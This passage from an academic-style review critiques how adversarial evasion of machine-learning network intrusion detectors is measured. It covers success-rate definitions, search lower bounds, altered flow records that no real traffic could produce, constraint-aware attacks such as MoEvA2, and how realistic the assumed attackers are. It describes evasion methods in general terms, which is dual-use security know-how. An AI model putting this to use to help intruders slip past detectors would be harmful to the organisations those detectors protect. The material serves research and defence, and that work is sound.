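In the invented example, the malicious traffic evasion rate is 1 − 360/900 = 60%, the same as E / D. If the attacker also adds 100 decoy flows and 45 of them raise alerts, the detection evasion rate is 1 − 405/900 = 55%. With enough badly disguised decoys, this rate would be negative, because the altered traffic would raise more alerts than the original. In most of Han and colleagues' tests, the two rates were less than 3 points apart, so the added packets raised few alerts. Both rates compare total alerts before and after the alteration, so both also fall when the detector catches altered flows that it originally missed.

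Han and colleagues point out that these rates depend heavily on the threshold. They add a measure that doesn't use it, the probability decline rate, which is the average proportional fall in the detector's score. The two kinds of measure can disagree badly, as their results against Kitsune show:

| Traffic | Malicious traffic evasion rate | Average fall in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Port scan | 97.66% | 54.57% |
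| Distributed denial of service | 55.94% | 99.99% |

Kitsune's score measures how unusual the traffic looks and has no upper limit. The flooding traffic's scores started many orders of magnitude higher than the other traffic's. A score that falls from 50,000 to 5 has dropped by 99.99% but still raises an alert if the threshold is 1. The port scan presumably started much closer to the threshold, so halving its score was usually enough to avoid an alert. The fall in score therefore measures how much the alteration changes the detector's output, but not how many alerts disappear. Han and colleagues don't use it to compare models, because the models' scores are on different scales.

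Moving the threshold changes all the counts. In the invented example, suppose the operator raises the threshold to cut false alarms, and the detector now catches 800 of the unaltered flows and 200 of the altered ones. The success rate rises from 64% to 80% under Alatawi's definition, from 60% to 75% under E / D, and from 54% to 60% under E / N.

### When the detector had already missed the flow

An attack success rate can consist mostly of malicious flows that the detector already missed before the attack changed them. For example, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and drew 50,000 malicious flows from the test set. They then used five black-box methods to try to disguise each flow by changing up to 22 features, mostly related to timing.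 They divided the number of successes by all 50,000 attempts to get the success rate, whether or not the detector had caught the original flow.

One of the attack families was infiltration, the traffic of an intruder operating from inside the network. When the neural networks classified each flow by type, they labelled between 91% and 97% of unaltered infiltration flows as benign.

The team then defended the networks by retraining them on altered examples and blocking any address that sent about 200 very similar flows, a sign of someone querying the detector with variants of one flow. Four of the five attack methods still succeeded in roughly 6% of attempts, and infiltration flows were among those that got through.

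Most of the evasions that got past the query detector took only one query. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the intrusion detector had already misclassified the original traffic as benign, so the attacker had no need to search for a change. Infiltration traffic made up 10% of the attempts, so the intrusion detector's ordinary misses on it could account for much of the remaining 6%.

The detector missed these flows because the team had removed three timing features that the alterations might affect. One of them, the total time between packets sent back to the initiator, turned out to be essential for recognising infiltration, and restoring it raised the detection rate above 97%. If the study had counted only flows detected before alteration, the success rate would have excluded these misses, and they would have appeared as a poor detection rate on clean traffic.

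The networks had low detection rates for unaltered infiltration, SQL injection and two kinds of web attack, and the evasion methods did well on these families. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the networks' vague decision boundaries, which make the flows easier to disguise. That is plausible, but a success rate over all attempts would be high here even if the alterations had achieved very little, because the networks already missed many of the unaltered flows.

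### What counts as a wrong answer

A detector that names the type of intrusion can mislabel an attack and still flag it as malicious. Zhang and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron that labelled 54% of one type of slow denial-of-service flow as FTP password guessing, so an analyst would still have received an alert, but for the wrong type of attack.

*NetGuise* (2026) gives separate formulas for untargeted and targeted success rates. The untargeted rate is the share of altered flows that the classifier assigns to any class other than the original one. The targeted rate is the share it assigns to a class the attacker chose. If the detector has two classes, benign and malicious, the two rates are equal for malicious flows. With fifteen classes, the untargeted rate can be high even when nearly every altered flow still raises an alert, so only a targeted rate with benign as the target measures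 evasion.

Some studies also alter benign traffic. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) defines its main success rate as the share of all correctly classified samples, benign ones included, that become misclassified. It also reports an "Evasion ASR" for malicious samples only and calls this the rate that matters for security operations. This narrower rate still counts any misclassification, so a flow that moves from one intrusion type to another may count as an evasion.

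Including benign flows in the attack success rate can change it a lot. In a hypothetical test, a detector initially catches 900 malicious flows and correctly classifies 9,900 benign ones. If the alterations cause 540 misses and 990 false alarms, the success rate is 60% for malicious flows but about 14% (1,530 / 10,800) over all traffic. An intruder might want to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, but that is a different aim from evasion and needs a separate rate.

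Studies also differ in how they treat altered flows that break the rules of network traffic. *NetGuise* counts them as failures unless it states otherwise. Suppose that 180 of the 900 altered flows in the example are invalid, including 140 of the 540 that the detector missed. Ignoring validity gives a success rate of 60%. Counting invalid flows as failures gives 400 / 900, or 44%, and excluding them from both the numerator and the denominator gives 400 / 720, or 56%. The last figure does not reflect how often the method produced invalid flows.

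### One attempt or the best of several

PGD's result can vary with its starting point. Suppose one run on the 900 detected flows disguises 540 and another disguises 520, with 470 flows in common. There are at least three ways to report this:

| Rule | Calculation | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the runs | 530 / 900 | 58.9% |
| Better run | 540 / 900 | 60.0% |
| Any run succeeds on the flow | 590 / 900 | 65.6% |

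Counting a flow as evaded if any run succeeds is the right rule for measuring how vulnerable the detector is. The same rule can be applied across methods, for example by running FGSM, PGD and a query search on every flow and counting a success if any of them works. However, it overstates how likely a single altered flow is to get through, because it assumes that the attacker knows which attempt worked.

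In black-box studies, each attack attempt involves many queries to the detector. The five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged between 357 and about 95,000 queries per successful attempt across the three networks. The experiments used stored data, where a failed query has no consequences. On a live network, each query is a flow that might raise an alert. Black-box success rates should therefore be reported with a query limit, just as white-box rates should be reported with ε.

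### Averages and sample size

A single success rate for a whole dataset can hide large differences between families of malicious traffic. Using HopSkipJump, one of the black-box methods, Zhang and colleagues evaded their multilayer perceptron in 35.7% of attempts when it only had to separate benign from malicious traffic. Almost none of the 14 families had a rate near that figure. The rate was 99% for the slow denial-of-service traffic mentioned above, and 0% for SSH password guessing and one kind of flood.

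The pooled rate also depends on how many flows each family contributes. Zhang and colleagues took at most 5,217 flows per family, so nine families each made up about 10% of the sample and SQL injection made up 0.05%. Giving all 14 families equal weight would change the rate from 35.7% to 32.7%. The difference between the two averages can be much larger. If 90% of a sample were SSH password guessing and the rest were the slow denial-of-service traffic, the pooled rate would be about 10% and the equal-weight rate about 50%.

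An average over datasets can hide large differences between them. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* reports evasion attack success rates (Evasion ASR) from 39% on NSL-KDD to 78% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for input changes prepared on other models. The mean over its five datasets is 56%, which is close to the result for only one of them.

Researchers can also average the success rate over a range of budgets. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) plots success against ε and reports the average height of the curve. If success rose in a straight line from 20% at ε = 0.1 to 60% at ε = 0.3, the average would be 40%. Averaging keeps researchers from picking a single convenient ε, but extending the range to implausibly large budgets usually raises the average.

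Success rates are imprecise for attack families with few flows. The sample contained 24 SQL injection flows, and HopSkipJump disguised 11 of them, or 45.8%. One more success would have added 4.2 points. If the flows are treated as independent draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65%, which is too wide to distinguish a family that is easy to disguise from one that is hard. Infiltration had 5,217 flows and a success rate of 56%, and its interval extends about 1.3 points either side.

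Even that is probably too narrow, because many flows from one intrusion tool are near-copies, and a method that disguises one will usually disguise the rest. In the extreme case, 5,217 copies of one flow would give a rate of either 0% or 100% and no information about any other flow.

### Why a rate found by search is a lower bound

Suppose a study states its budget, threshold and count, and reports that PGD evaded the detector on 60% of detected flows. This result doesn't show that the other 40% are safe within that budget.

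For each detected flow, either some permitted change brings the score down to the threshold or none does. Call the share of flows for which such a change exists W, the worst case. A search method tries a limited number of changes. If one of them works, a working change certainly exists. If none works, a change that the method never tried might still work. So the measured rate F can't be higher than the worst case:

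F ≤ W

Han and colleagues note that a successful attack sets an upper limit on the detector's robustness. Establishing a lower limit requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change evades the detector, which they say takes too much computation for practical systems.

The gap between F and W can be zero. For the forty-feature linear detector described earlier, if every value within the L∞ budget is allowed, FGSM makes the best possible change, so its success rate is the worst case. A measured rate of 100% also leaves no gap. For a neural network with a lower measured rate, the gap is usually unknown.

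Results sometimes show that an attack's success rate understates how many records can be disguised. Any change allowed at ε = 0.05 is also allowed at ε = 0.1, so the number that can be disguised can't fall as ε grows. Yet Espindola and colleagues found that FGSM, when it could alter both timing and volume features, disguised fewer records once ε passed 0.05. At the larger budget, FGSM must have missed some records that it had disguised at the smaller one and that could still be disguised.

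Letting an attack change more features gives a similar check. With ε = 0.1, PGD disguised 3,895 of the 4,788 detected records when it could change only volume features, and 3,871 when it could also change timing features. An attacker who can change both groups can leave timing unchanged, so at least 3,895 records were vulnerable in the wider setting too. FGSM's count fell much further, from 3,467 with volume features alone to 2,910 with both groups.

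In *Protocol-Aware Auditing*, FGSM succeeded 64.1% of the time and PGD 52.9%, averaged over budgets. The result of an FGSM step lies inside the budget that PGD searches, so PGD's lower figure can't be the worst case. Testing with PGD alone would have made these detectors look more robust than they were.

Espindola and colleagues ran PGD once per record, for 30 steps and without random restarts, and they describe their results as those of this fixed search. If a flow counts as evaded whenever any attempt works, adding restarts or methods can raise the rate but cannot lower it. When several quite different searches stop finding new evasions, that is evidence, but not proof, that the measured rate is close to the worst case.

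The inequality applies to one detector, one threshold, one set of flows and one set of permitted changes. A real intruder may succeed less often than the measured rate, because a budget on flow records may include changes that no real traffic could produce. A measured rate of 60% can therefore be below the worst case within the budget and still overstate the success of an intruder who can only send packets.

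## Altered flow records that no real traffic could produce

FGSM and PGD can change each number in a flow record independently, within the budget, but the exporter computes many of those numbers from the same packets. When a researcher edits the finished record, the result can describe a flow that could not exist and still count as a successful evasion.

### Why flow features depend on one another

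In the password-guessing example, the outside machine sent 12 packets averaging 150 bytes, for a total of 1,800 bytes, or 750 bytes per second over 2.4 seconds. Suppose a researcher keeps the packet count fixed and either multiplies or divides each of the other values by 1.18, whichever lowers the detector's score. A factor of 1.18 is the typical effect of ε = 0.05 on Zaro's logarithmic scale.

| Feature | Original | Altered |
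| --- | --- | --- |
| Packets sent forward | 12 | 12 |
| Mean size of those packets | 150 bytes | 177 bytes |
| Total bytes forward | 1,800 | 1,525 |
| Duration | 2.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Forward bytes per second | 750 | 885 |

Each altered value is plausible by itself, but no sequence of packets could have these five values together. Twelve packets averaging 177 bytes total 2,124 bytes, where the record has 1,525, and 1,525 bytes over 2.8 seconds is 545 bytes per second, where the record has 885. The gradient gives each feature its own direction of change, and training doesn't force the network to weight the total consistently with the mean and the count.

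A mean must lie between the smallest and largest values. If a flood consists entirely of 60-byte packets, the smallest, mean and largest sizes are all 60, so raising only the mean produces an impossible record. If the target never replied, the exporter writes zeros for the reply statistics, so the record can't contain an average gap of 0.2 seconds between reply packets. Control flags belong to TCP, so they can't appear in a flow that uses UDP, a simpler protocol with no connection to set up.

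Any record that a correct exporter computes from real traffic satisfies all of these rules, but a record can satisfy them all and still be one that no real traffic could produce. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which compares attacks that respect such rules with attacks that ignore them, treats the rules as necessary but not sufficient for a realistic record.

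### Similar success rates, different damage

Espindola and colleagues measured how often evasion breaks these rules. Their detector, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, takes 24 timing features and 25 volume features, which describe bytes and packet sizes. They scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across the training data. They then applied FGSM and PGD to the 4,788 denial-of-service records that the detector had caught, at 14 budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1. Each method could alter the timing features, the volume features or both ("mixed").

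They then converted the altered values back to seconds and bytes and ran eight checks:

- Two fields that both hold the total number of bytes must agree, for the whole flow, the forward packets and the reply packets (three checks).
- The variance of the packet sizes must equal the square of their standard deviation.
- The mean packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest, for the whole flow, the forward packets and the reply packets (three checks).
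- In a flow without replies, 13 features that describe replies must all be zero.

All 4,937 unaltered denial-of-service records passed every check that applied to them, so any new contradiction comes from the alteration. These are the results at the largest budget, ε = 0.1:

| Features altered | Method | Attack success rate | Detected records with a new contradiction | Evaded without a new contradiction |
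| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45% | 2.94% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 59.98% | 35.74% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.41% | 95.38% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 95.95% | 0.02% |
| Mixed | FGSM | 60.78% | 95.45% | 0.9% |
| Mixed | PGD | 80.85% | 95.59% | 0.1% |

Timing-only and mixed FGSM had nearly the same success rate, but timing-only left most records consistent and mixed made almost all of them contradictory. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the success rate counting only evasions that pass the checks. Volume-only PGD had the highest success rate of the six configurations before the checks, but only one of its 3,895 evasions passes them.

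The true share of impossible records in the timing-only results could be well above 2.94%. Every contradiction found there came from the check for flows without replies, the only check that involves timing features. No check tests, for example, whether the mean gap between packets exceeds the largest gap.

The volume results are also hard to interpret, because the checks are very strict. They allow a difference of only 0.001 plus a hundred-thousandth of the larger value, so two fields that should both hold 1,800 bytes fail if they differ by more than about 0.02 bytes. An error of a tenth of a byte counts the same as an error of a thousand bytes. The 95% figures therefore show that the methods almost always break the rules, but not by how much.

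A second measure applies to the records as a group. In ordinary traffic, many features rise and fall together, as packet counts and byte counts do. Espindola and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of features before and after the alteration. They counted 219 strongly correlated pairs, those with an absolute correlation of at least 0.5.

| Features altered (PGD, ε = 0.1) | Average change in correlation | Strong pairs that changed sign |
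| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | 0.214 | 60 |
| Volume | 0.063 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.267 | 63 |

Volume changes broke the rules within nearly every record but hardly disturbed the correlations between features, whereas timing changes reversed the correlations in more than a quarter of the strongly correlated pairs. A study that checked only the rules or only the correlations would miss much of the damage.

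The average change in correlation generally grew with ε. For mixed FGSM it kept growing past ε = 0.05, where the success rate was already falling, so a larger ε can distort correlations more and produce fewer evasions.

The team also altered the timing of the packets, their length or both, and then ran the exporter again. Every resulting record passed the checks, and none of the 219 strong pairs changed sign. This is expected, because the exporter always computes the total and the mean from the same packets. New timestamps can change how the exporter groups packets into flows, so the researchers could not match each altered record to its original or calculate how often the altered traffic evaded the detector.

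### Impossible records in other studies

Other studies find similar rates with other rules and datasets. Zaro checked eight formulas that CICFlowMeter uses, such as bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test flow satisfied them. Averaged over the eight formulas, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke a formula involving a changed feature. The rate was at least 74% even at ε = 0.05, so limiting the attack to small changes does not prevent the problem.

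Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* that up to 80.3% of altered NSL-KDD records were invalid. They counted a record as invalid if it broke rules about protocols and categories, such as the rule that a record must belong to exactly one protocol. Carlini and Wagner's method produced the fewest invalid records, probably because it looks for the smallest change that works. FGSM and PGD produced many because they tend to alter every feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* also reports that a large proportion of examples are invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks.

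Hand-written rules can be incomplete, so Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues learned rules from data in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021). Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and discards each one that a genuine record breaks. For a version of NSL-KDD cut down to 11 features, 5,330 rules survived, and up to 82% of the examples that PGD produced violated them. However, a learned rule may only reflect what the dataset happens to contain. Genuine records from the test set broke learned rules 401 times, a rate of 1.7%, so some of the altered records that break these rules may be unusual rather than impossible.

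Exporter bugs can also produce contradictions in unaltered data. For example, the division bug in CICFlowMeter described earlier would cause some ratios to fail a strict check. A violation rate is therefore informative only if the researcher has run the same checks on the original records, as Espindola and colleagues and Zaro did.

### The argument that distortion explains the evasions

If so many altered records are impossible, a detector may not be wrong to call them benign. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest that the misclassifications might come from "mere distortions of the underlying classes of traffic" and not from real weaknesses in the detector. They applied two popular evasion methods to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They present this explanation as an intuition and their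 results as an initial warning, and conclude that researchers should be extremely cautious about drawing lessons on robustness and defence from such attacks.

The argument seems to need three premises:

- The alteration changes the record so much that it no longer describes the kind of traffic its label names.
- "Benign" is then not clearly a wrong answer.
- Without the distortion, the detector would classify the record correctly.

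The correlation results and the size of the permitted changes are better evidence that records are distorted than the rule violations are. A flood record whose two byte totals differ by a tenth of a byte is impossible, but it is still obviously the record of a flood. On a linear scale where the longest training flow lasts 120 seconds, however, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 12 seconds, so a flow that lasted a hundredth of a second could become a 12-second one. Such a record could pass every consistency check and still describe very different traffic.

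Whether a detector is wrong to label altered traffic benign depends on what that traffic would do. If a flood slows down enough for its target to cope, it no longer denies service, and a detector that ignores it is arguably right. In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues accept that altered flows must keep their attack behaviour, but they explain that this is hard to verify because re-creating the network behind NSL-KDD with modern hardware would change how the attacks behave, and because it is difficult to know whether the information gathered by a scanning attack was useful to the intruder.

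In most of these experiments, nobody knows the correct label of the altered record. Researchers calculate attack success rates as if the label were still "malicious", but the distortion argument rests on the premise that it often is not. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping each feature within the range observed for that type of attack in the data. This rules out extreme changes, but a record can stay within every range and still combine the values in a way that no working attack would.

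The claim that evasions would disappear without the distortion is the easiest of the three to test, at least for distortion that breaks rules. Researchers can discard the impossible records, repair them, or search only among consistent ones, and these methods produce quite different results.

### Discarding or repairing impossible records

Grini and colleagues discarded altered flow records that no real traffic could produce. The severity of most attacks on their classifier, their measure of the damage done, then fell by between 52.49% and 99.84%. When they prepared the changes on a convolutional network, FGSM, PGD and two other methods produced no valid records. This shows that methods designed for images rarely produce valid flow records by accident. It is little evidence about the detector, because there might be valid evasions that these methods were not designed to find.

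Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran PGD on 389 botnet records from CTU-13, a dataset of legitimate and botnet traffic from a university campus. The dataset's features obey 360 rules that relate them to one another. The network misclassified every altered record, but none of them obeyed the rules. The researchers then used a mathematical solver to repair each altered record by finding a nearby one that obeyed the rules. The network detected all of the repaired records.

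The evidence so far fits the distortion argument well. But the solver searched only for a record that obeyed the rules and did not take the detector's score into account, so it may have undone the part of the change that evaded the detector.

Zaro repaired the records during the search instead. After every step, the experiment recomputed the derived features from the others, so the next step started from a record that satisfied all eight formulas. The detection rates on altered flows hardly moved:

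| Detector and test | Without repair | With repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, worst result for ε up to 0.2 | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Transformer, worst result for ε up to 0.2 | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network, query search at ε = 0.5 | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer, query search at ε = 0.5 | 66.7% | 65.6% |

The worst result for ε up to 0.2 is the lowest detection rate in any of the FGSM, PGD and query-search tests. Repair cut the misses from 9.1% to 5.7% for the convolutional network but increased them for the transformer. The differences for the query search at ε = 0.5 were not statistically significant. Repair did not remove most of the evasions, as it should have if the contradictions had caused most of them.

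Repair can also change a derived feature by more than ε allows, because the feature combines the changes in the features it is computed from. In the password-guessing example, if the altered total of 1,525 bytes and the altered duration of 2.8 seconds are kept, the byte rate has to fall from 750 to 545. That is a factor of 1.38, although ε allowed only 1.18. Whether this exceeds the attacker's budget depends on how the study defines the budget. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies the limit to the features that the attacker controls directly and allows the derived totals to follow. It warns that not every resulting record could come from editing a packet trace, and Zaro gives the same warning about the repaired flows.

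### Searching only among consistent records

The most direct test is to make the rules part of the search. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that measures how badly a record breaks it. For a rule that two quantities must be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. In the password-guessing example, total bytes should equal packet count times mean size, so the penalty is

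|1,525 − 12 × 177| = 599

A consistent record has a total penalty of zero. Two methods were tried on the CTU-13 network. One is a version of PGD that subtracts the penalty from the loss it tries to increase. The other, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best lower the detector's score, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules.

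| Method | Obeyed the rules | Evaded the detector | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD with penalty | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three methods found no consistent evasions, and the fourth found one for every record. For this network, the contradictions in PGD's records came from PGD and were not needed to fool the detector. Because of the lower-bound problem described in the previous section, the first three rows alone would have wrongly suggested that the rules protected the detector.

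The rules did limit the attacker when the detector was a random forest trained on the same data. MoEvA2 found consistent evasions for only 5.41% of the records. The protection the rules give therefore depends on the detector as well as on the search.

Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues found that protocol rules did not protect detectors, contrary to their expectation. They adapted JSMA, which alters a few features at a time, so that every change respects which features can go with TCP, UDP or ICMP (the protocol for network status messages). Given full knowledge of the neural network, the method disguised at least 99% of the records they attempted on both NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, about as often as it fooled image classifiers. On one network trained on NSL-KDD, it changed about four features per record on average.

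They also fixed random sets of features and tried to disguise 317 representative attack records by changing only the rest, creating more than 17 million altered records. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. They argue that even if some features must stay fixed to preserve the attack's behaviour, changing the others can be enough to evade the detector. This is reasonable, but the features an intruder must keep fixed are not a random set, and if the detector relies mainly on those, evasion may be much harder.

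The rules would also let the method turn a flow that uses TFTP, a simple file-transfer service over UDP, into an FTP flow over TCP. The new record respects the protocols, but it describes a different service, and the original attack probably would not survive the switch. The rules don't check arithmetic either, so a total could still disagree with its parts. The results are better evidence that real traffic could produce the altered records than that those records still describe the same attack.

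In 2021, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, including some of the same people, emphasized instead that constraints add robustness. Much of the difference comes from method. They let PGD produce records without regard to the constraints, repaired them afterwards, and counted every record they could not repair as correctly classified. Their headline gain of 34 percentage points in accuracy also came from a dataset of phishing websites, not network traffic. When they used a method that changes one feature per step, no more than 10% of its records broke a constraint after ten steps, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the repair almost always worked. Both papers are consistent with the view that constraints stop methods that ignore them but are much less of an obstacle to methods that take them into account.

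### What a network's answer to an impossible record reveals

An altered record that evades the detector reveals something about the detector even if no real traffic could produce that record. The training data contains only consistent records, so the network has not been trained to handle one whose total and mean do not match. If it classifies such a record as benign, it probably has not learned to recognise attacks by how their features fit together, and it may instead rely on a few values that happened to separate the classes in the dataset.

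In the NSL-KDD experiment, the adapted JSMA kept making the same changes, setting the service to IRC, an old chat protocol, and raising the count of accesses to sensitive files. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues found that records with these values were mostly benign in the training data. An unrealistic alteration was enough to show that the network had learned this quirk of the dataset.

Training results also give some evidence that impossible records are related to a detector's real weaknesses. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening* trained botnet detectors on records altered by PGD, none of which obeyed the rules, and then tested them with FENCE, which produces only consistent records. On traffic from the Neris botnet, the share of FENCE's records that the detector caught rose from 0% to 100%, while its performance on unaltered traffic barely changed. On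 two other botnets, the share rose from 84.85% and 70.84% to 100%.

This may not carry over to other settings. In the same study, text classifiers trained on misspelled words gained much less protection against synonym swaps than classifiers trained on synonym swaps. Also, FENCE edits flow records, not packets. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) used FGSM on flow records and a second method that changes the traffic before the exporter runs, again with normal and denial-of-service traffic. They call hardening detectors with altered records questionable, especially when the attacker changes the traffic itself.

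## What an attacker can change in practice

An intruder normally cannot edit a flow record, because the exporter computes it from packets that a router has copied, and both machines belong to the organisation under attack. The intruder can influence the record only by changing the traffic that passes the router. Published evasion experiments differ in how much of this process they reproduce.

### The record, the traffic and the attacker's machine

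Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, trace how an intruder's traffic reaches the detector. The intruder runs a program on a machine they control, and the machine sends packets. A router or switch copies the packets and passes the copies on to the exporter and the detector. A researcher can make changes at any of these points, but a real intruder has less access to the points closer to the detector.

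| Where the change happens | What the researcher does | Who could do the same on a live network | What must survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow record | Edits the numbers the exporter has computed | Someone who controls the exporter or the detector | The relations between features, and an intrusion that the record alone cannot confirm |
| Traffic | Edits packets, usually in a saved capture | The sender, for outgoing packets; for captured ones, someone who controls the router | A working connection and the intrusion's purpose |
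| Attacker's machine | Runs the intrusion differently and captures the new traffic | Anyone who controls that machine | The intrusion's purpose, since the machine's own software keeps the connection valid |

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues place attacks that alter only the record among the least realistic. They add that an intruder who had taken over the detector would have more direct ways to reach their goals than subtly changing its input.

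Researchers still edit records, partly because doing so isolates the model's behaviour. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls this a standard protocol but acknowledges that some of the changes may not match any real traffic. It justifies budgets up to 0.1 as modest adjustments to timing, sizes or counts that an attacker could plausibly make. Even if each adjustment is plausible by itself, the combination often is not, as the broken feature relations in the previous section showed.

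Changing the traffic is more realistic than changing the detector's input directly, but editing a saved capture does not reproduce the conditions of a live network. Once packets leave the intruder's machine, the network can delay, lose or resend them, and the intruder cannot control which copies the router makes. The target sends the replies, so the intruder can influence them only by changing what the target is replying to.

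elShehaby and Matrawy scored how easily an attacker could change each feature through the traffic without breaking the connection or the intrusion. They rated 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 as easy to change and 25 as effectively out of reach. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018 the counts were 31 and 38 out of 88. Gaps between outgoing packets are easy to change, for example, but a new destination address would send the intrusion to the wrong machine. These ratings depend partly on the researchers' own scoring rules, which they later used to design a defence.

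A change can also keep the connection valid and still defeat the intrusion. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate this with a slow denial-of-service attack that occupies a web server by holding many connections open. The intruder sends a packet on each connection every 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. Suppose an evasion method produces three altered records, all of which fool the detector:

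| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | The attack still works |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | The server closes the connection, so the attack fails |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No traffic could produce this record |

A consistency check would reject the record with gaps of 26 and 24 seconds but accept the one with gaps of 18 and 32 seconds. Rejecting that one requires knowing the server's time limit, which the flow record does not include. An attack success rate that counted all three records as successes would be three times too high.

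### Working back from a record to real traffic

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms. The "problem space" is the set of real objects being classified, such as programs, documents or network traffic. A function φ converts each object z into a list of features x = φ(z). For a flow detector, φ is the exporter, which turns traffic into flow records. A method such as PGD finds a change δ that makes the detector misclassify x + δ, but the attacker then needs real traffic whose record is x + δ.

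Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It's hard because φ usually can't be inverted. Many packet sequences give the same flow record, and many lists of numbers correspond to no packet sequence at all. An exporter also counts packets and cuts flows at fixed times, so a researcher can't simply backpropagate the detector's gradient through it to the packets.

The attacker can instead apply a transformation T to the real traffic and hope that its record lands near the target:

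φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here η denotes the side effects, meaning changes to features the attacker did not set out to alter. In the password-guessing example, suppose the search selects only an increase in mean packet size, from 150 to 177 bytes. Adding 27 bytes to each of the 12 outgoing packets achieves this, but also raises the total from 1,800 to 2,124 bytes and the rate from 750 to 885 bytes per second. If the detector treats high byte totals as suspicious, the side effects could cancel the benefit.

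elShehaby and Matrawy think that side effects make traffic changes unpredictable and can undermine an evasion. That is a reasonable expectation when the attacker cannot see the detector, but side effects can also help by accident. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that the difficulty is not always prohibitive, at least for software. Using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, they automatically modified malicious apps to evade a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it. Each app took a matter of minutes.

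They argue that a study working on real objects should state four constraints. The list below applies them to flows:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding a delay before an outgoing packet.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. For password guessing, a test could check that the server received every guess.
- Plausibility means that the result does not look odd to a person who inspects it.
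- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any step before the classifier, such as equipment that discards malformed packets.

This list does not include a limit on feature changes, and Pierazzi and colleagues found such limits less relevant to real objects. Tripling a flow's duration doesn't matter to an intruder if the passwords still reach the server.

### What the attacker knows and can find out

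The white-box, black-box and transfer settings describe what a researcher assumes the attacker knows. Apruzzese and colleagues ask how an intruder would get that knowledge. They assume the intruder already controls a machine inside the monitored network and wants to stay unnoticed, and they consider five kinds of "power" over the detector.

| Power | How realistic they consider it |
| --- | --- |
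| Reading or adding to the training data | Unlikely, since the data sits on a protected machine or on the vendor's own network |
| Knowing the trained model | Unlikely, since few machines can even contact the detector |
| Knowing the features | Partial knowledge is realistic because detectors use similar features, but full knowledge is not |
| Seeing the detector's answers | Limited at best, unless the intruder can obtain the same commercial product |
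| Choosing what to alter | Traffic is realistic, finished records are not |

Black-box methods depend on the detector's answers, but each trial on a live network can raise an alert, so an intruder has to send few trials and spread them over days or weeks. The alerts go to the administrator's console, where the intruder can't see them. If the organisation automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, the intruder can learn something from which connections fail. The intruder could also buy the same product and test it privately, but that means finding out which product the organisation uses and imitating its network. Under these conditions, an intruder would find it very hard to make as many queries as Zhang and colleagues reported on stored data.

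The most realistic attacker in this scheme alters traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Few experiments test such an attacker. Of the 38 entries in a list of attacks published up to March 2021, only five involve changing traffic.

A 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward matches practical conditions. They changed the contents of packets while knowing only some of the detector's features. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%, a success rate of about 30%. In another traffic experiment, an automated agent evaded a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases, but it could query the detector dozens of times and see the results.

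Researchers have also evaded a working commercial classifier, the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The model was included in the browser, which anyone could install, so the researchers could test web pages as often as they liked. They lowered one page's phishing score from 0.99 to 0.45. Outsiders have no comparable access to a network detector on a protected server.

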